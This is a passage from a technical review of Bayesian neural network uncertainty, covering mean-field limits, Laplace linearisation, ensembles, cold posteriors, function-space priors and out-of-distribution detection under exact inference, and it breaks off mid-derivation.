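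Candidates can fit equally well and still disagree. Let $Z_j$ be the matrix of hidden features that candidate $j$ produces at the training inputs, with one column per example. The evidence depends on $Z_j$ only through $Z_j^\top Z_j$, which contains the inner products between the features of each pair of training examples. The prediction at a new input also depends on the features there, so two candidates can have the same evidence but make different predictions. For example, rotating the training features leaves their inner products unchanged. The network needs different inner weights to produce the rotated features, and because of the nonlinear activation, these weights need not rotate the features at other inputs in the same way.

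In their first experiments, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidates from a Gaussian distribution for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They varied the number of inputs $d$, hidden units $p$ and training examples $n$, and counted the candidates with a posterior weight above one in a million. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates passed. With more inputs and $n$ close to $p$, often only one did. Many of the predictive distributions had several separate peaks.

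In these experiments, the predictive variance tended to fall as the networks and datasets grew, but this may be because the list of candidates was finite. The log evidence of a candidate is a sum over examples, so small differences in fit add up. An average difference of 0.01 per example makes one candidate about 22,000 times more probable than another after 1,000 examples. A random list may therefore contain only one candidate that fits well enough, even though the continuous space it represents contains many.

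Fisher and Marzouk built lists of 1,000 candidates that all had the same high evidence. They rotated the features, chose different negative inputs for units with zero output, and varied the inner weights in ways that did not affect the training examples. The candidates still made different predictions, and rotating the features and varying the inner weights tended to change the predictions most.

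With these lists, the predictive variance rose when $n$, $p$ and $d$ grew in proportion. This differs from adding data to a fixed network, because the number of weights grows much faster than the number of training examples. A network with 100 inputs and 170 hidden units has 17,170 weights, or about 245 for each of 70 training examples. Making all three quantities ten times larger gives about 2,430 weights per example.

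The formula is exact for the discrete prior, but its relevance to ordinary Bayesian networks is less certain. The individual weights of the constructed candidates have a slightly wider distribution than the Gaussian one, but this comparison ignores correlations between weights and does not show how much probability a continuous Gaussian prior would put near such candidates. Fisher and Marzouk recognise that a continuous prior could fill in the gaps between the peaks, or that one group of weights could dominate. Filling in the gaps would make the distribution smoother, but an approximation based on one candidate would still be too confident. The experiments specify the outputs by their variance instead of using data from a real task, so they do not show how much uncertainty would shrink when there is a strong pattern to learn.

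### Whether the prior favours functions that generalise

When several functions fit the training data equally well, only the prior can make one more probable than another. In *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gelada and Buckman argue that Bayesian networks can therefore give useful uncertainties only if their priors favour functions that generalise to new inputs.

Their argument starts from the fact that neural networks can fit incorrect labels. Take the correct training data $D$ and add some examples with wrong labels. A large network can fit this combined dataset perfectly, so there is a function $g$ that is right on all of $D$ and wrong on other inputs. The true function $f^*$ also fits $D$ perfectly. Both have a likelihood of 1 on $D$, which means that

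$$\frac{p(f^* \mid D)}{p(g \mid D)} = \frac{p(f^*)}{p(g)} .$$

If the prior gives the two functions about the same probability, so does the posterior. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior generalization-agnostic. However large $D$ becomes, this prior does not help determine the model's prediction at an input outside $D$.

Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the prior gives all 1,024 functions from inputs to labels the same probability. After nine labels, only two functions remain, and they disagree about the tenth input. The model gives each label for that input a probability of 0.5, as it did before it had any data. If the prior had made one of these functions 99 times more probable than the other, the model would be 99% confident, and whether it was right would depend on the prior.

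This part of the argument is sound. Gelada and Buckman go further and suggest that common Gaussian weight priors may be generalization-agnostic, meaning that they give similar density to solutions that generalise well and solutions that generalise badly. Their reasoning is that these priors give similar density to nearby weight settings, and training usually moves the weights only a little from their starting point, whether the labels are correct or corrupted. They describe this as speculation and recognise that Bayesian networks often generalise in practice. They suggest this may be because the approximations in use are far from the true posterior.

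Wilson takes the opposite view of these priors. He agrees that the prior over functions is the one that matters, but argues that a vague prior over weights does not imply a vague prior over functions. Convolutional networks with weights sampled from the prior produce structured functions because the architecture builds in assumptions about images, whereas a vague prior placed directly on functions would produce white noise. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) studies this implied prior over functions further.

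Wilson's tutorial distinguishes the functions a model can represent (its support) from those that are likely under its prior (its inductive biases). A network's ability to fit corrupted labels shows that the functions that fit them are in its support, but not how probable they are, since a flexible model can still strongly favour simple functions.

Gelada and Buckman also compare the wrong quantities in their informal argument. Two weight settings can have the same prior density while the functions they compute have very different prior probabilities, because a function's probability depends on how many weight settings compute it or something close to it. If the region of weights around $f^*$ has 1,000 times the volume of the region around $g$, and the density is the same in both, $f^*$ is 1,000 times as probable. This doesn't prove that the good functions have the larger regions, but similar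 densities are no evidence against this.

Wilson's case also has a weakness, because a flat prior over the weights still favours some functions over others. He says that under a vague prior the likelihood determines how much each weight setting counts in the average, which makes the average independent of the choice of coordinates. Predictions are unchanged if one transforms the prior together with the weights, but a prior that is flat in one set of coordinates is generally not flat in another. Experiments are needed to determine whether a flat prior over the weights favours the right functions.

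Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues achieved high accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with a Gaussian weight prior and HMC, which stays close to the true posterior. This is the best evidence that the prior distinguishes between good and bad functions, because otherwise predictions on new images would have been close to chance. It also makes poor approximation of the posterior, which Gelada and Buckman suggested, an unlikely explanation for the success of these networks.

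A prior can favour functions that do well on familiar inputs and still allow weight variation that harms predictions on other inputs. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute the poor results of HMC on corrupted images to weight directions that the training inputs leave undetermined.

Improving the prior is not straightforward either. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reports better performance on several image datasets with priors modelled on the weights of trained networks. The cold posterior effect occurs when an artificially sharpened posterior predicts better than the ordinary one. These priors reduced the effect only in fully connected networks and slightly strengthened it in residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers.

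## What approximate inference does to the two uncertainties

The weight variances and confidences reported for Bayesian neural networks almost always come from an approximate posterior, and either can differ from its value under the exact posterior. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two causes of this difference. The family of distributions that a method searches may contain no good approximation, or the method may fail to select one that the family does contain.

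### Uncertainty between two clusters

Suppose that the training inputs form two clusters with a gap between them. Many functions fit both clusters and differ in the gap, so predictions there should be less certain. Foong and colleagues prove that a mean-field posterior cannot represent this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let $p$ and $q$ be inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and let $r$ be a point between them that is closer to the origin than either. For any independent Gaussian distribution over the weights,

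$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)] .$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it cannot exceed 0.14 at $r$. The theorem also covers some, but not all, lines that miss the origin. For Monte Carlo dropout that does not drop inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. Changing the prior or the optimiser does not remove these limits, because both results hold for every member of the family.

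The proof starts from the output weights $v_m$. If the inner weights are fixed and the output weights are independent, the output variance is a sum of terms $\mathrm{Var}[v_m]\,\phi(\cdot)^2$, plus a constant for the bias. Each term is zero up to some point and then rises, so the sum cannot rise in the gap and fall again at the next cluster. Negative covariances between the weights could make the variance fall, but the mean-field approximation sets all covariances to zero.

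Consider three hidden units with fixed inner weights,

$$f(x) = v_1\,\phi(x+1) + v_2\,\phi(x) + v_3\,\phi(x-1),$$

and data that require $f(-1) = f(1) = 0$. Output weights of $(c, -2c, c)$ satisfy this for every $c$ and give $f(0) = c$. If $c$ is a standard Gaussian, the function is certain at the data and uncertain between them. Making the three weights independent, with the same variances of 1, 4 and 1, destroys this.

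| Output weights | Sum of weight variances | Variance at $x=-1$ | At $x=0$ | At $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Variational inference can restore the fit at $x = 1$ only by shrinking the variances of $v_1$ and $v_2$, which also removes the uncertainty at $x = 0$. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same point using HMC samples from a network with two hidden units. The kinks in the function move from sample to sample, but the weights vary together so that the function still fits both data points.

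Foong and colleagues used HMC and a Gaussian process to check that the exact posterior behaves differently. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and the exact posterior of a network converges to one as the network gets wider. On a dataset with two clusters, both reference methods were much less certain between the clusters than at the data, while mean-field inference and dropout were equally confident in both places.

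### What depth changes

Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, a mean-field posterior can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance function on a bounded region as closely as desired, so the family is no longer the obstacle. In their construction, one unit of the second hidden layer supplies the mean. Another outputs $\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is the desired variance. A weight with mean 0 and variance 1 multiplies this output, so the product has variance $h(x)$. All the other weights can have variance close to zero.

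Training did not produce such solutions. Between the clusters, the standard deviation under mean-field inference was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and extra layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from a distribution with about the right mean and variance, optimisation removed the uncertainty in the gap, so the variational objective is at least partly the cause.

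*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful about depth and stresses that the one-layer theorem requires many conditions. It presents a trained mean-field network with three layers of 100 units whose uncertainty increases in the gap. This shows that training can produce such a network, but one example is little evidence that it usually does.

The failure can greatly increase error when a learner uses predictive variance to choose data. Foong and colleagues tested this on a naval dataset with 14 input variables, adding 50 labels to an initial five. With the Gaussian process, choosing the most uncertain inputs gave a test error of 0.04, against 0.12 for random choices. With one-layer mean-field inference, random choices gave an error of 0.15, but choosing the most uncertain inputs gave 0.94, hardly better than always predicting the average.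 The mean-field learner had chosen no points from whole clusters that lay between others. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty and choosing at random did about equally well.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

Mean-field inference can also leave too much predictive uncertainty. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) study networks with odd activation functions ($\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$), such as tanh. They assume Gaussian noise, standard Gaussian priors and layers scaled by $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the width. As $M$ grows with the dataset fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior.

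A linear version of the network shows why:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m b_m x .$$

Suppose there are ten observations at $x = 1$ with mean 2 and noise variance 1. Under a mean-field posterior with means $\bar a_m$ and $\bar b_m$, the mean prediction at $x = 1$ is $\tau = \sum_m \bar a_m \bar b_m/\sqrt M$. The KL divergence from the prior is at least

$$\tfrac12\sum_m (\bar a_m^2 + \bar b_m^2) \;\ge\; \sum_m \bar a_m \bar b_m = \tau\sqrt M .$$

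Raising the mean prediction from 0 to $\tau$ improves the expected log-likelihood by at most $20\tau - 5\tau^2$. With 100 units, a mean of about 1 best balances this gain against the KL penalty. With 400 or more units, the penalty exceeds the gain for every positive $\tau$, so the best mean is 0. As the width grows, the exact posterior's mean prediction approaches 1.82 and the variance of the function at $x=1$ approaches 0.09, whereas under mean-field inference this variance returns to its prior value of 1.

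The individual weight variances would not reveal the difference, because in a wide network the exact posterior also leaves each weight's distribution close to its prior. Slight dependences among hundreds of weights determine the function, and the mean-field approximation discards these dependences.

Coker and colleagues describe their bounds as too loose for networks of ordinary width, but in a small experiment with two data points, networks with more than 1,000 units had a mean prediction within about 0.01 of the prior's. The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks, because the average output of a ReLU unit depends on the input even under the prior. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset that a very wide mean-field ReLU network can model, but in their tests on other datasets, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse.

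### Sampled and linearised Laplace

The Laplace approximation allows dependences between weights, but its Gaussian can cover many weight settings that fit the data badly. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 whose MAP solution was 80.9% accurate. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the Laplace posterior reduced accuracy to 21.7%. A linearised model with the same posterior reached 81.4%.

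The linearised model is the first-order approximation from the previous section, taken around the MAP solution instead of the posterior mean. It uses the sensitivities $J(x)$ of the output to the weights, so it is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Predicting with this model helps because, as Immer and colleagues explain, practical Laplace methods have already linearised the network. Finding all the network's second derivatives takes too much computation, so these methods use the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix, which is $\sum_i J(x_i)^\top J(x_i)$ for Gaussian noise of variance 1. Together with the prior term, this matrix gives the exact posterior of the linearised model, which should therefore also make the predictions.

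Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the damage to directions in weight space along which, to first order, no training prediction changes. The data do not constrain these directions, so the Gaussian keeps its full prior variance there. Because the real network is nonlinear in its weights, a long step along one of them changes its predictions, even though the linearised model's training predictions stay the same.

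The $a \cdot b$ example has one such direction. With unlimited data and a true product of 2, one MAP solution is $a = b = \sqrt2$, and the unconstrained direction raises $a$ while lowering $b$ equally. Samples from the GGN-based posterior are therefore

$$a = \sqrt2 + \frac{t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \sqrt2 - \frac{t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad ab = 2 - \frac{t^2}{2},$$

where $t$ is a standard Gaussian. The sampled products have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The linearised model gives exactly 2 with no variance, as the exact posterior does. The straight line of samples touches the curve $ab = 2$ only at the MAP solution.

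Roy and colleagues proposed replacing the single Gaussian step with many small random steps, recomputing the GGN matrix at each step and moving only in directions that change the training predictions. They compared the three methods on test images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10.

| Predictions from the Laplace approximation | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled networks | 14.6% | 71.7% |
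| Linearised model | 92.6% | 86.3% |
| Many small steps | 98.7% | 90.5% |

Sampling did less damage on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a narrow prior there to get meaningful samples. A narrow prior reduces the underfitting, but it also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost nothing.

Roy and colleagues count any weight change that preserves the training predictions as a reparametrisation. Some of these changes alter predictions on new inputs, which rescaling a ReLU neuron does not. Their sampler does not move in these directions, so it may miss uncertainty that appears only away from the training data. The linearised model can keep some of this uncertainty, because a weight change that has no effect on the training predictions may still change the prediction at a new input through $J(x)$.

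### What the spread of an ensemble represents

A deep ensemble gets its spread from training, without an explicit posterior. Without weight decay, in the linear model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \varepsilon$ with training inputs that all have $x_2 = 0$, every member converges to the same $w_1$, so the ensemble has no uncertainty about $w_1$, however few the data. Training never changes $w_2$, so its spread is that of the random starting values. With weight decay, $w_2$ shrinks to zero in every member and its spread disappears too. In a neural network, members also differ because training from different starting points leads to different minima of the loss.

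An ensemble can sample the exact posterior of a linear model if its training changes. In the one-weight model with observations at $x = 1$, give each member its own prior draw $w_0$ and add fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ of variance 1 to each label. Minimising $(w - w_0)^2 + \sum_i (y_i + \varepsilon_i - w)^2$ gives

$$w = \frac{w_0 + \sum_i (y_i + \varepsilon_i)}{1+n},$$

which has the posterior's mean and its variance of $1/(1+n)$. Coker and colleagues cite work by He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) that gives ensembles a Bayesian interpretation using the theory of very wide networks, whose training is nearly linear in the weights.

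Wilson, unlike Choi and colleagues, regards ensembles as approximate Bayesian model averaging. They disagree partly about whether "Bayesian" describes the procedure or the result. An ordinary ensemble gives equal weight to each solution it finds, whereas a posterior weights each region by its fit, prior density and volume. But if only predictions matter, the test is how close an ensemble's predictions come to those of the exact posterior, and the HMC comparison by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues favoured ensembles over mean-field inference. That result does not justify treating the spread of an ensemble's weights as an estimate of posterior variance.

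### Posterior temperature

Researchers also change the posterior deliberately. A tempered posterior has a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T} .$$

$T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. A cold posterior, with $T < 1$, concentrates on the best-fitting weights, and only the MAP solution remains as $T$ approaches 0. In the one-weight model, the weight variance becomes $T/(1+n)$. After nine observations, $T = 0.1$ lowers the weight variance from 0.1 to 0.01 and the predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ from 11 to 2. The ordinary posterior reaches these variances after 99 observations.

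Some methods temper only the likelihood, which is equivalent to counting each example $1/T$ times. Multiplying the KL term of the variational objective by $T$ has the same effect.

Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that cold posteriors predict better. They sampled deep networks with a method related to HMC that takes less computation because it uses small batches of data. The averaged predictions were worse than those of an ordinarily trained network at $T = 1$, but better at temperatures well below 1. This is awkward for the Bayesian case, since $T = 1$ should be best on average if the model and prior are right.

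Wenzel and colleagues judged their sampler accurate enough and suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. Networks drawn from a standard Gaussian prior tended to put nearly all images into a few classes. However, the mixed results of *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* suggest that a more realistic prior is not enough to remove the effect.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. They found little sign of the effect with HMC, and it mostly disappeared from the earlier experiments when they turned augmentation off. It is unclear how many independent examples the augmented copies represent, so the usual likelihood may give the data too little weight.

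Another explanation is that the likelihood overstates label noise. Aitchison (2020) points out that image datasets often include only images on which several people agreed. If $S$ labellers independently choose a class with probability $p$, they all choose it with probability $p^S$. Using this as the likelihood is the same as tempering the ordinary likelihood with $T = 1/S$, so the cold posterior would be the correct one.

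Inexact inference may also contribute. Coker and colleagues suggest that in variational methods a low temperature may offset the KL term's excessive pull towards the prior. This cannot be the whole explanation if Wenzel and colleagues were right about their sampler, which has no KL term.

These explanations are compatible, and the best evidence is against a single cause. Noci and colleagues (2021) produced the effect separately with artificial curation, augmentation and poor priors. Augmentation was sufficient but not necessary, and a real curated dataset did not show the effect. Temperature is still used in practice. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) weight the KL term, also call this weight a temperature, and recommend tuning it on validation performance. Tuning may improve predictions, but it makes the weight variance and confidence depend on the temperature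 as well as on the prior and the data.

### Setting the prior on functions

Function-space inference puts the prior on the network's outputs. Someone can then specify, for example, that the function is smooth or periodic, which is hard to express through weights. The method still adjusts a distribution over weights, but the objective compares the functions it produces with the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}(q_f \,\Vert\, p_f),$$

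where $q_f$ and $p_f$ are the approximate posterior and the prior over functions. Weight settings that compute the same function count as one. The objective is therefore indifferent to how widely the weights spread among them.

But the KL divergence is infinite for most Gaussian-process priors. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) attributes this to a mismatch of dimensions. A network with finitely many weights can produce only a small subset of all possible functions, and the Gaussian process gives that subset probability zero. For example, the one-weight model $f(x) = wx$ always has $f(2) = 2f(1)$. If the prior makes $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ independent Gaussians, they satisfy this equation with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite even when computed at only these two inputs.

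Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by deriving the prior over functions from a weight prior in the same network. The divergence between the distributions over functions can then be no larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, which is finite. Computing it exactly would require finding the largest divergence over all finite sets of inputs, so they linearise the network and take the maximum over a few random sets, known as context points. For CIFAR-10 they draw some of these points from CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, and choose a prior that has high uncertainty on them. High uncertainty on such images is then partly a result of the training objective.

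Cinquin and Bamler object that a prior derived from weights is as hard to specify as any other weight prior. They keep the Gaussian process and add a constant $\gamma$ to the variance of both distributions in every direction, which makes the divergence finite. In the one-weight example, if $w$ has mean 0 and variance 0.2, and the prior variances of $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ are 1, the divergence is 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for $\gamma = 0.01$ and 6.4 nats for $\gamma = 0.000001$. The objective is well defined, but the reported uncertainty now depends partly on $\gamma$.

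### Low-rank posteriors and other recent methods

Toure and Stephens keep inference in weight space but restore some of the dependences that mean-field inference discards. They write each $m \times n$ weight matrix as a product of two narrow matrices,

$$W = AB^\top, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times r},$$

and fit an independent Gaussian to each entry of $A$ and $B$. Every such $W$ has rank at most $r$. A 128-by-128 matrix needs 32,768 means and variances under ordinary mean-field inference, but only 7,680 with $r = 15$.

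Weights that share a factor can vary together. With $r = 1$, two weights in the same row are $A_1B_1$ and $A_1B_2$. If the three entries are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 0.1, then each weight has variance 0.21 and their correlation is 0.48. The factors also bring back the redundancy of the $a \cdot b$ example, since doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves $W$ unchanged.

Toure and Stephens call this posterior singular, in a different sense from Watanabe's, because it puts all its probability on the low-rank matrices, which have zero volume among all matrices. The differential entropy of $W$ is therefore minus infinity, even though the sampled networks make different predictions. A KL divergence from an ordinary Gaussian prior on $W$ would be infinite, so the objective uses the divergence on $A$ and $B$ instead.

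In a transformer that classified film reviews, the low-rank posterior reached 80.6% accuracy, against 75.2% for ordinary mean-field inference and 82.5% for a five-member ensemble. It used 1.5 million parameters, while the ensemble used 49.6 million. On forecasts of air pollution in Beijing, the low-rank and mean-field prediction intervals each contained 79% of the outcomes, while the ensemble's contained only 31%. On predictions of death in intensive care, the low-rank posterior had a worse log-likelihood than both mean-field inference and the ensemble. These comparisons are useful for judging predictions, but they do not show whether the low-rank uncertainties are closer to the exact ones, because none of the reference methods closely approximates the exact posterior.

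Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, dispense with the usual posterior. Starting from a fitted network, they repeatedly sample a label from the network's own prediction and take a shrinking gradient step towards it. Many independent runs give a distribution over weights. In the one-weight model with inputs at $x = 1$, step $k$ is

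$$w_k = w_{k-1} + \frac{\tau}{n+k}\,(\tilde y_k - w_{k-1}),$$

where $\tilde y_k$ is the sampled label and $\tau$ is a scale that the user chooses. The final variance is $\tau^2\sum_{k \ge 1} 1/(n+k)^2$. For $n = 9$ and $\tau = 1$ this is 0.105, close to the exact posterior variance of 0.1. Setting $\tau = 2$ quadruples both the weight variance and the epistemic part of the predictive variance, without any change in the data.

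## Whether unfamiliar inputs raise predictive uncertainty

An accurate approximation of the posterior helps to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the exact posterior is uncertain about them. Many papers assume that it is, and test new inference methods by how well their uncertainty detects OOD inputs. The usual argument for the assumption is as follows:

1. Many functions fit the training data.
2. These functions agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on other inputs.
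3. The posterior keeps all of them.
4. Disagreement among sampled networks therefore marks an input as unfamiliar.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, dispute this argument even for exact inference. They count an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is improbable or impossible under the training distribution $p(x)$, and they measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the sampled networks' outputs. They acknowledge that OOD inputs have no agreed mathematical definition. For example, a little noise can move a photograph outside the set of natural images, though few people would call the result unfamiliar.

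### Data that settle every prediction

D'Angelo and Henning start with a thought experiment about a model that contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The data come from $g$ and cover a limited range of inputs. Once the data have ruled out $h$, only $g$ remains, so there is no disagreement inside or outside that range.

For example, let $g(x) = 0$ and $h(x) = 1$, with noise of variance 1 and equal prior probabilities. Each observation adds 0.5 on average to the log of the ratio of $g$'s probability to $h$'s. After 20 observations, $g$ is typically about 22,000 times as probable as $h$, and the variance of the function is about 0.00005 at every input. The model is therefore as certain at $x = 1{,}000$ as it is between 0 and 1, even if all the observations lie between 0 and 1.

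D'Angelo and Henning accept that neural networks can represent many functions that fit the data in one region and differ elsewhere, but they doubt that this flexibility is enough to make predictions uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement at a new input also depends on how probable the remaining functions are. In the earlier example with ten inputs, a prior that strongly favoured one of the two remaining functions was enough to make the model confident. The second premise is therefore a claim about the prior over functions, which depends on both the architecture and the prior over the weights.

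### Kernels and distance from the data

Because very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes, D'Angelo and Henning could study this prior with exact inference. A Gaussian process with mean zero is defined by its kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After $n$ observations with Gaussian noise, the variance of the function at $x^*$ is

$$\sigma^2(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x^*)\,k(x^*, x_i),$$

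where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the kernel, the noise and the locations of the inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is the reduction due to the data.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2l^2)$, where the length scale $l$ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere, and each training input reduces the variance only nearby. The sum of these reductions resembles a kernel density estimate, which approximates the input density $p(x)$ by placing a small bump at each training input. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the uncertainty under this kernel as roughly a constant minus $p(x)$, as the disagreement argument requires.

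The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network behaves differently. With one hidden layer, no biases and a suitable scale for the weights, it is

$$k(x, x') = \frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}{\pi}\,\bigl[\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The prior variance is now $\lVert x\rVert^2$, so it grows with the length of the input, and the covariance depends on lengths and angles instead of distance.

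One training input at $(1, 0)$, with a noise variance of 0.01, is enough to show the effect. The table gives the function's posterior variance under each kernel, with $l = 1$ for the RBF kernel.

| Input | RBF kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the training input | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| $(10, 0)$ | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| $(0, 10)$ | 1.00 | 90 |
| $(0, 0.1)$ | 0.64 | 0.0090 |

Under the ReLU kernel, the variance is lower at $(0, 0.1)$ than at the training input, even though $(0, 0.1)$ lies in a direction with no data. The variance is 90 times larger at $(0, 10)$ than at $(10, 0)$, although both are about equally far from the training input. Adding biases raises the variance near the origin, but the kernel still does not measure distance.

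D'Angelo and Henning found a similar pattern with two-dimensional data from two Gaussian clusters. The RBF kernel's uncertainty followed the outline of the clusters, while that of a two-layer ReLU network did not, although both fitted the data well. With data on two concentric rings, a good detector of unfamiliar inputs should be uncertain at the centre and between the rings, but ReLU networks were not.

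Unfamiliar inputs can also raise uncertainty if the network has a suitable architecture. Networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and their uncertainty on the two clusters looked almost identical to the RBF kernel's. Networks built from radial basis functions also came close, although their uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plot. The failure therefore comes from common architectures and their priors, not from Bayesian inference in general.

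### Finite networks and images

Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning repeated the two-cluster experiment on finite-width networks using HMC. At moderate widths, the uncertainty already resembled that of the infinitely wide network. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), an earlier version of the work, includes ReLU networks with 5 and 100 units per layer. Because these experiments used HMC, poor approximation is unlikely to explain the results. In classification, too, D'Angelo and Henning found that ReLU networks sampled with HMC often agreed in regions without training data.

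The scale of the weight prior also affected predictive uncertainty. In a one-dimensional regression, a Gaussian prior whose variance shrinks as the layer gets wider and one whose variance does not both fit the data well, but they gave very different uncertainties away from it.

All these experiments use one or two input dimensions, where distance is easy to interpret. For images, D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish two handwritten digits from MNIST. They used 1,000 training images, and treated the labels as the numbers $-1$ and $1$ so that inference stayed exact. The OOD images were either the other eight digits or clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives averages over five pairs of digits.

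| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $l = 1$ | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $l = 5$ | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $l = 10$ | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The RBF kernel loses its advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to pixel distance being a poor measure of image similarity. Some out-of-distribution (OOD) images are closer to the training images than some ordinary test images are, so no length scale gives low uncertainty on all the test images and high uncertainty on all the OOD images.

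These results also weaken the practical case against ReLU networks. D'Angelo and Henning show a digit with much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing, but they chose the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing picture. An AUROC of 0.995 means that such reversals are rare. The usual argument does not explain why the ReLU kernel works well on this test, so it is hard to predict how well it will work on another.

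### Prior knowledge that applies beyond the data

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with OOD detection. Suppose we know that a function repeats with a certain period, and we choose a kernel that allows only such functions. One observation then gives information about every later repetition. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.0099 both at the observed input and a thousand periods away. Under an RBF kernel with a length scale of one period, the variance at the distant input would be back to 1.

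On periodic data, the mean squared test error averaged 0.014 (standard deviation 0.008) for the periodic kernel and 0.029 (standard deviation 0.016) for the RBF kernel, so the difference in error is not decisive. The periodic kernel also had higher log evidence, at $-23.5$ against $-27.6$, but its uncertainty did not show where the training data lay.

If the function repeats everywhere, a periodic model's prediction a thousand periods from the training data is accurate and its confidence is justified. Its uncertainty is then a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs, because unfamiliarity makes no difference to the answer, so the goals of justified confidence and detecting unfamiliar inputs conflict. If the function stops repeating outside the observed range, the same confidence is a mistake that nothing in the training data would reveal.

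Designing a prior that imposes periodicity only near the data and remains vague elsewhere would require deciding in advance where "elsewhere" begins. Methods that match a network's prior to a chosen distribution over functions have the same problem, because they enforce the match only on a specified set of inputs. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on examples of OOD data.

### Confidence far from the data

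Ordinary ReLU classifiers tend to grow more confident as the input moves away from the data because they are piecewise linear. The input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logit is a linear function of the input. A straight path away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the logit changes at a constant rate, and unless that rate is zero, the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. Hein and colleagues (2019) showed that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident in this way in almost every direction.

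Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that uncertainty about the weights can limit this confidence. Let $\delta$ be the distance along the path. In the last region, the mean logit grows in proportion to $\delta$, and so does the sensitivity of the logit to the weights. By the first-order formula, the variance of the logit then grows as $\delta^2$. Write the mean as $a\delta$ and the variance as $b\delta^2$, with $a$ positive, and ignore constant terms. The earlier approximation for Gaussian logits, rewritten with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, gives

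$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{a\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi b\delta^2/8}}\right) \;\to\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{\pi b/8}}\right) \quad \text{as } \delta \to \infty .$$

The distance cancels in the limit because the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate. For $a = 3$, the confidence is:

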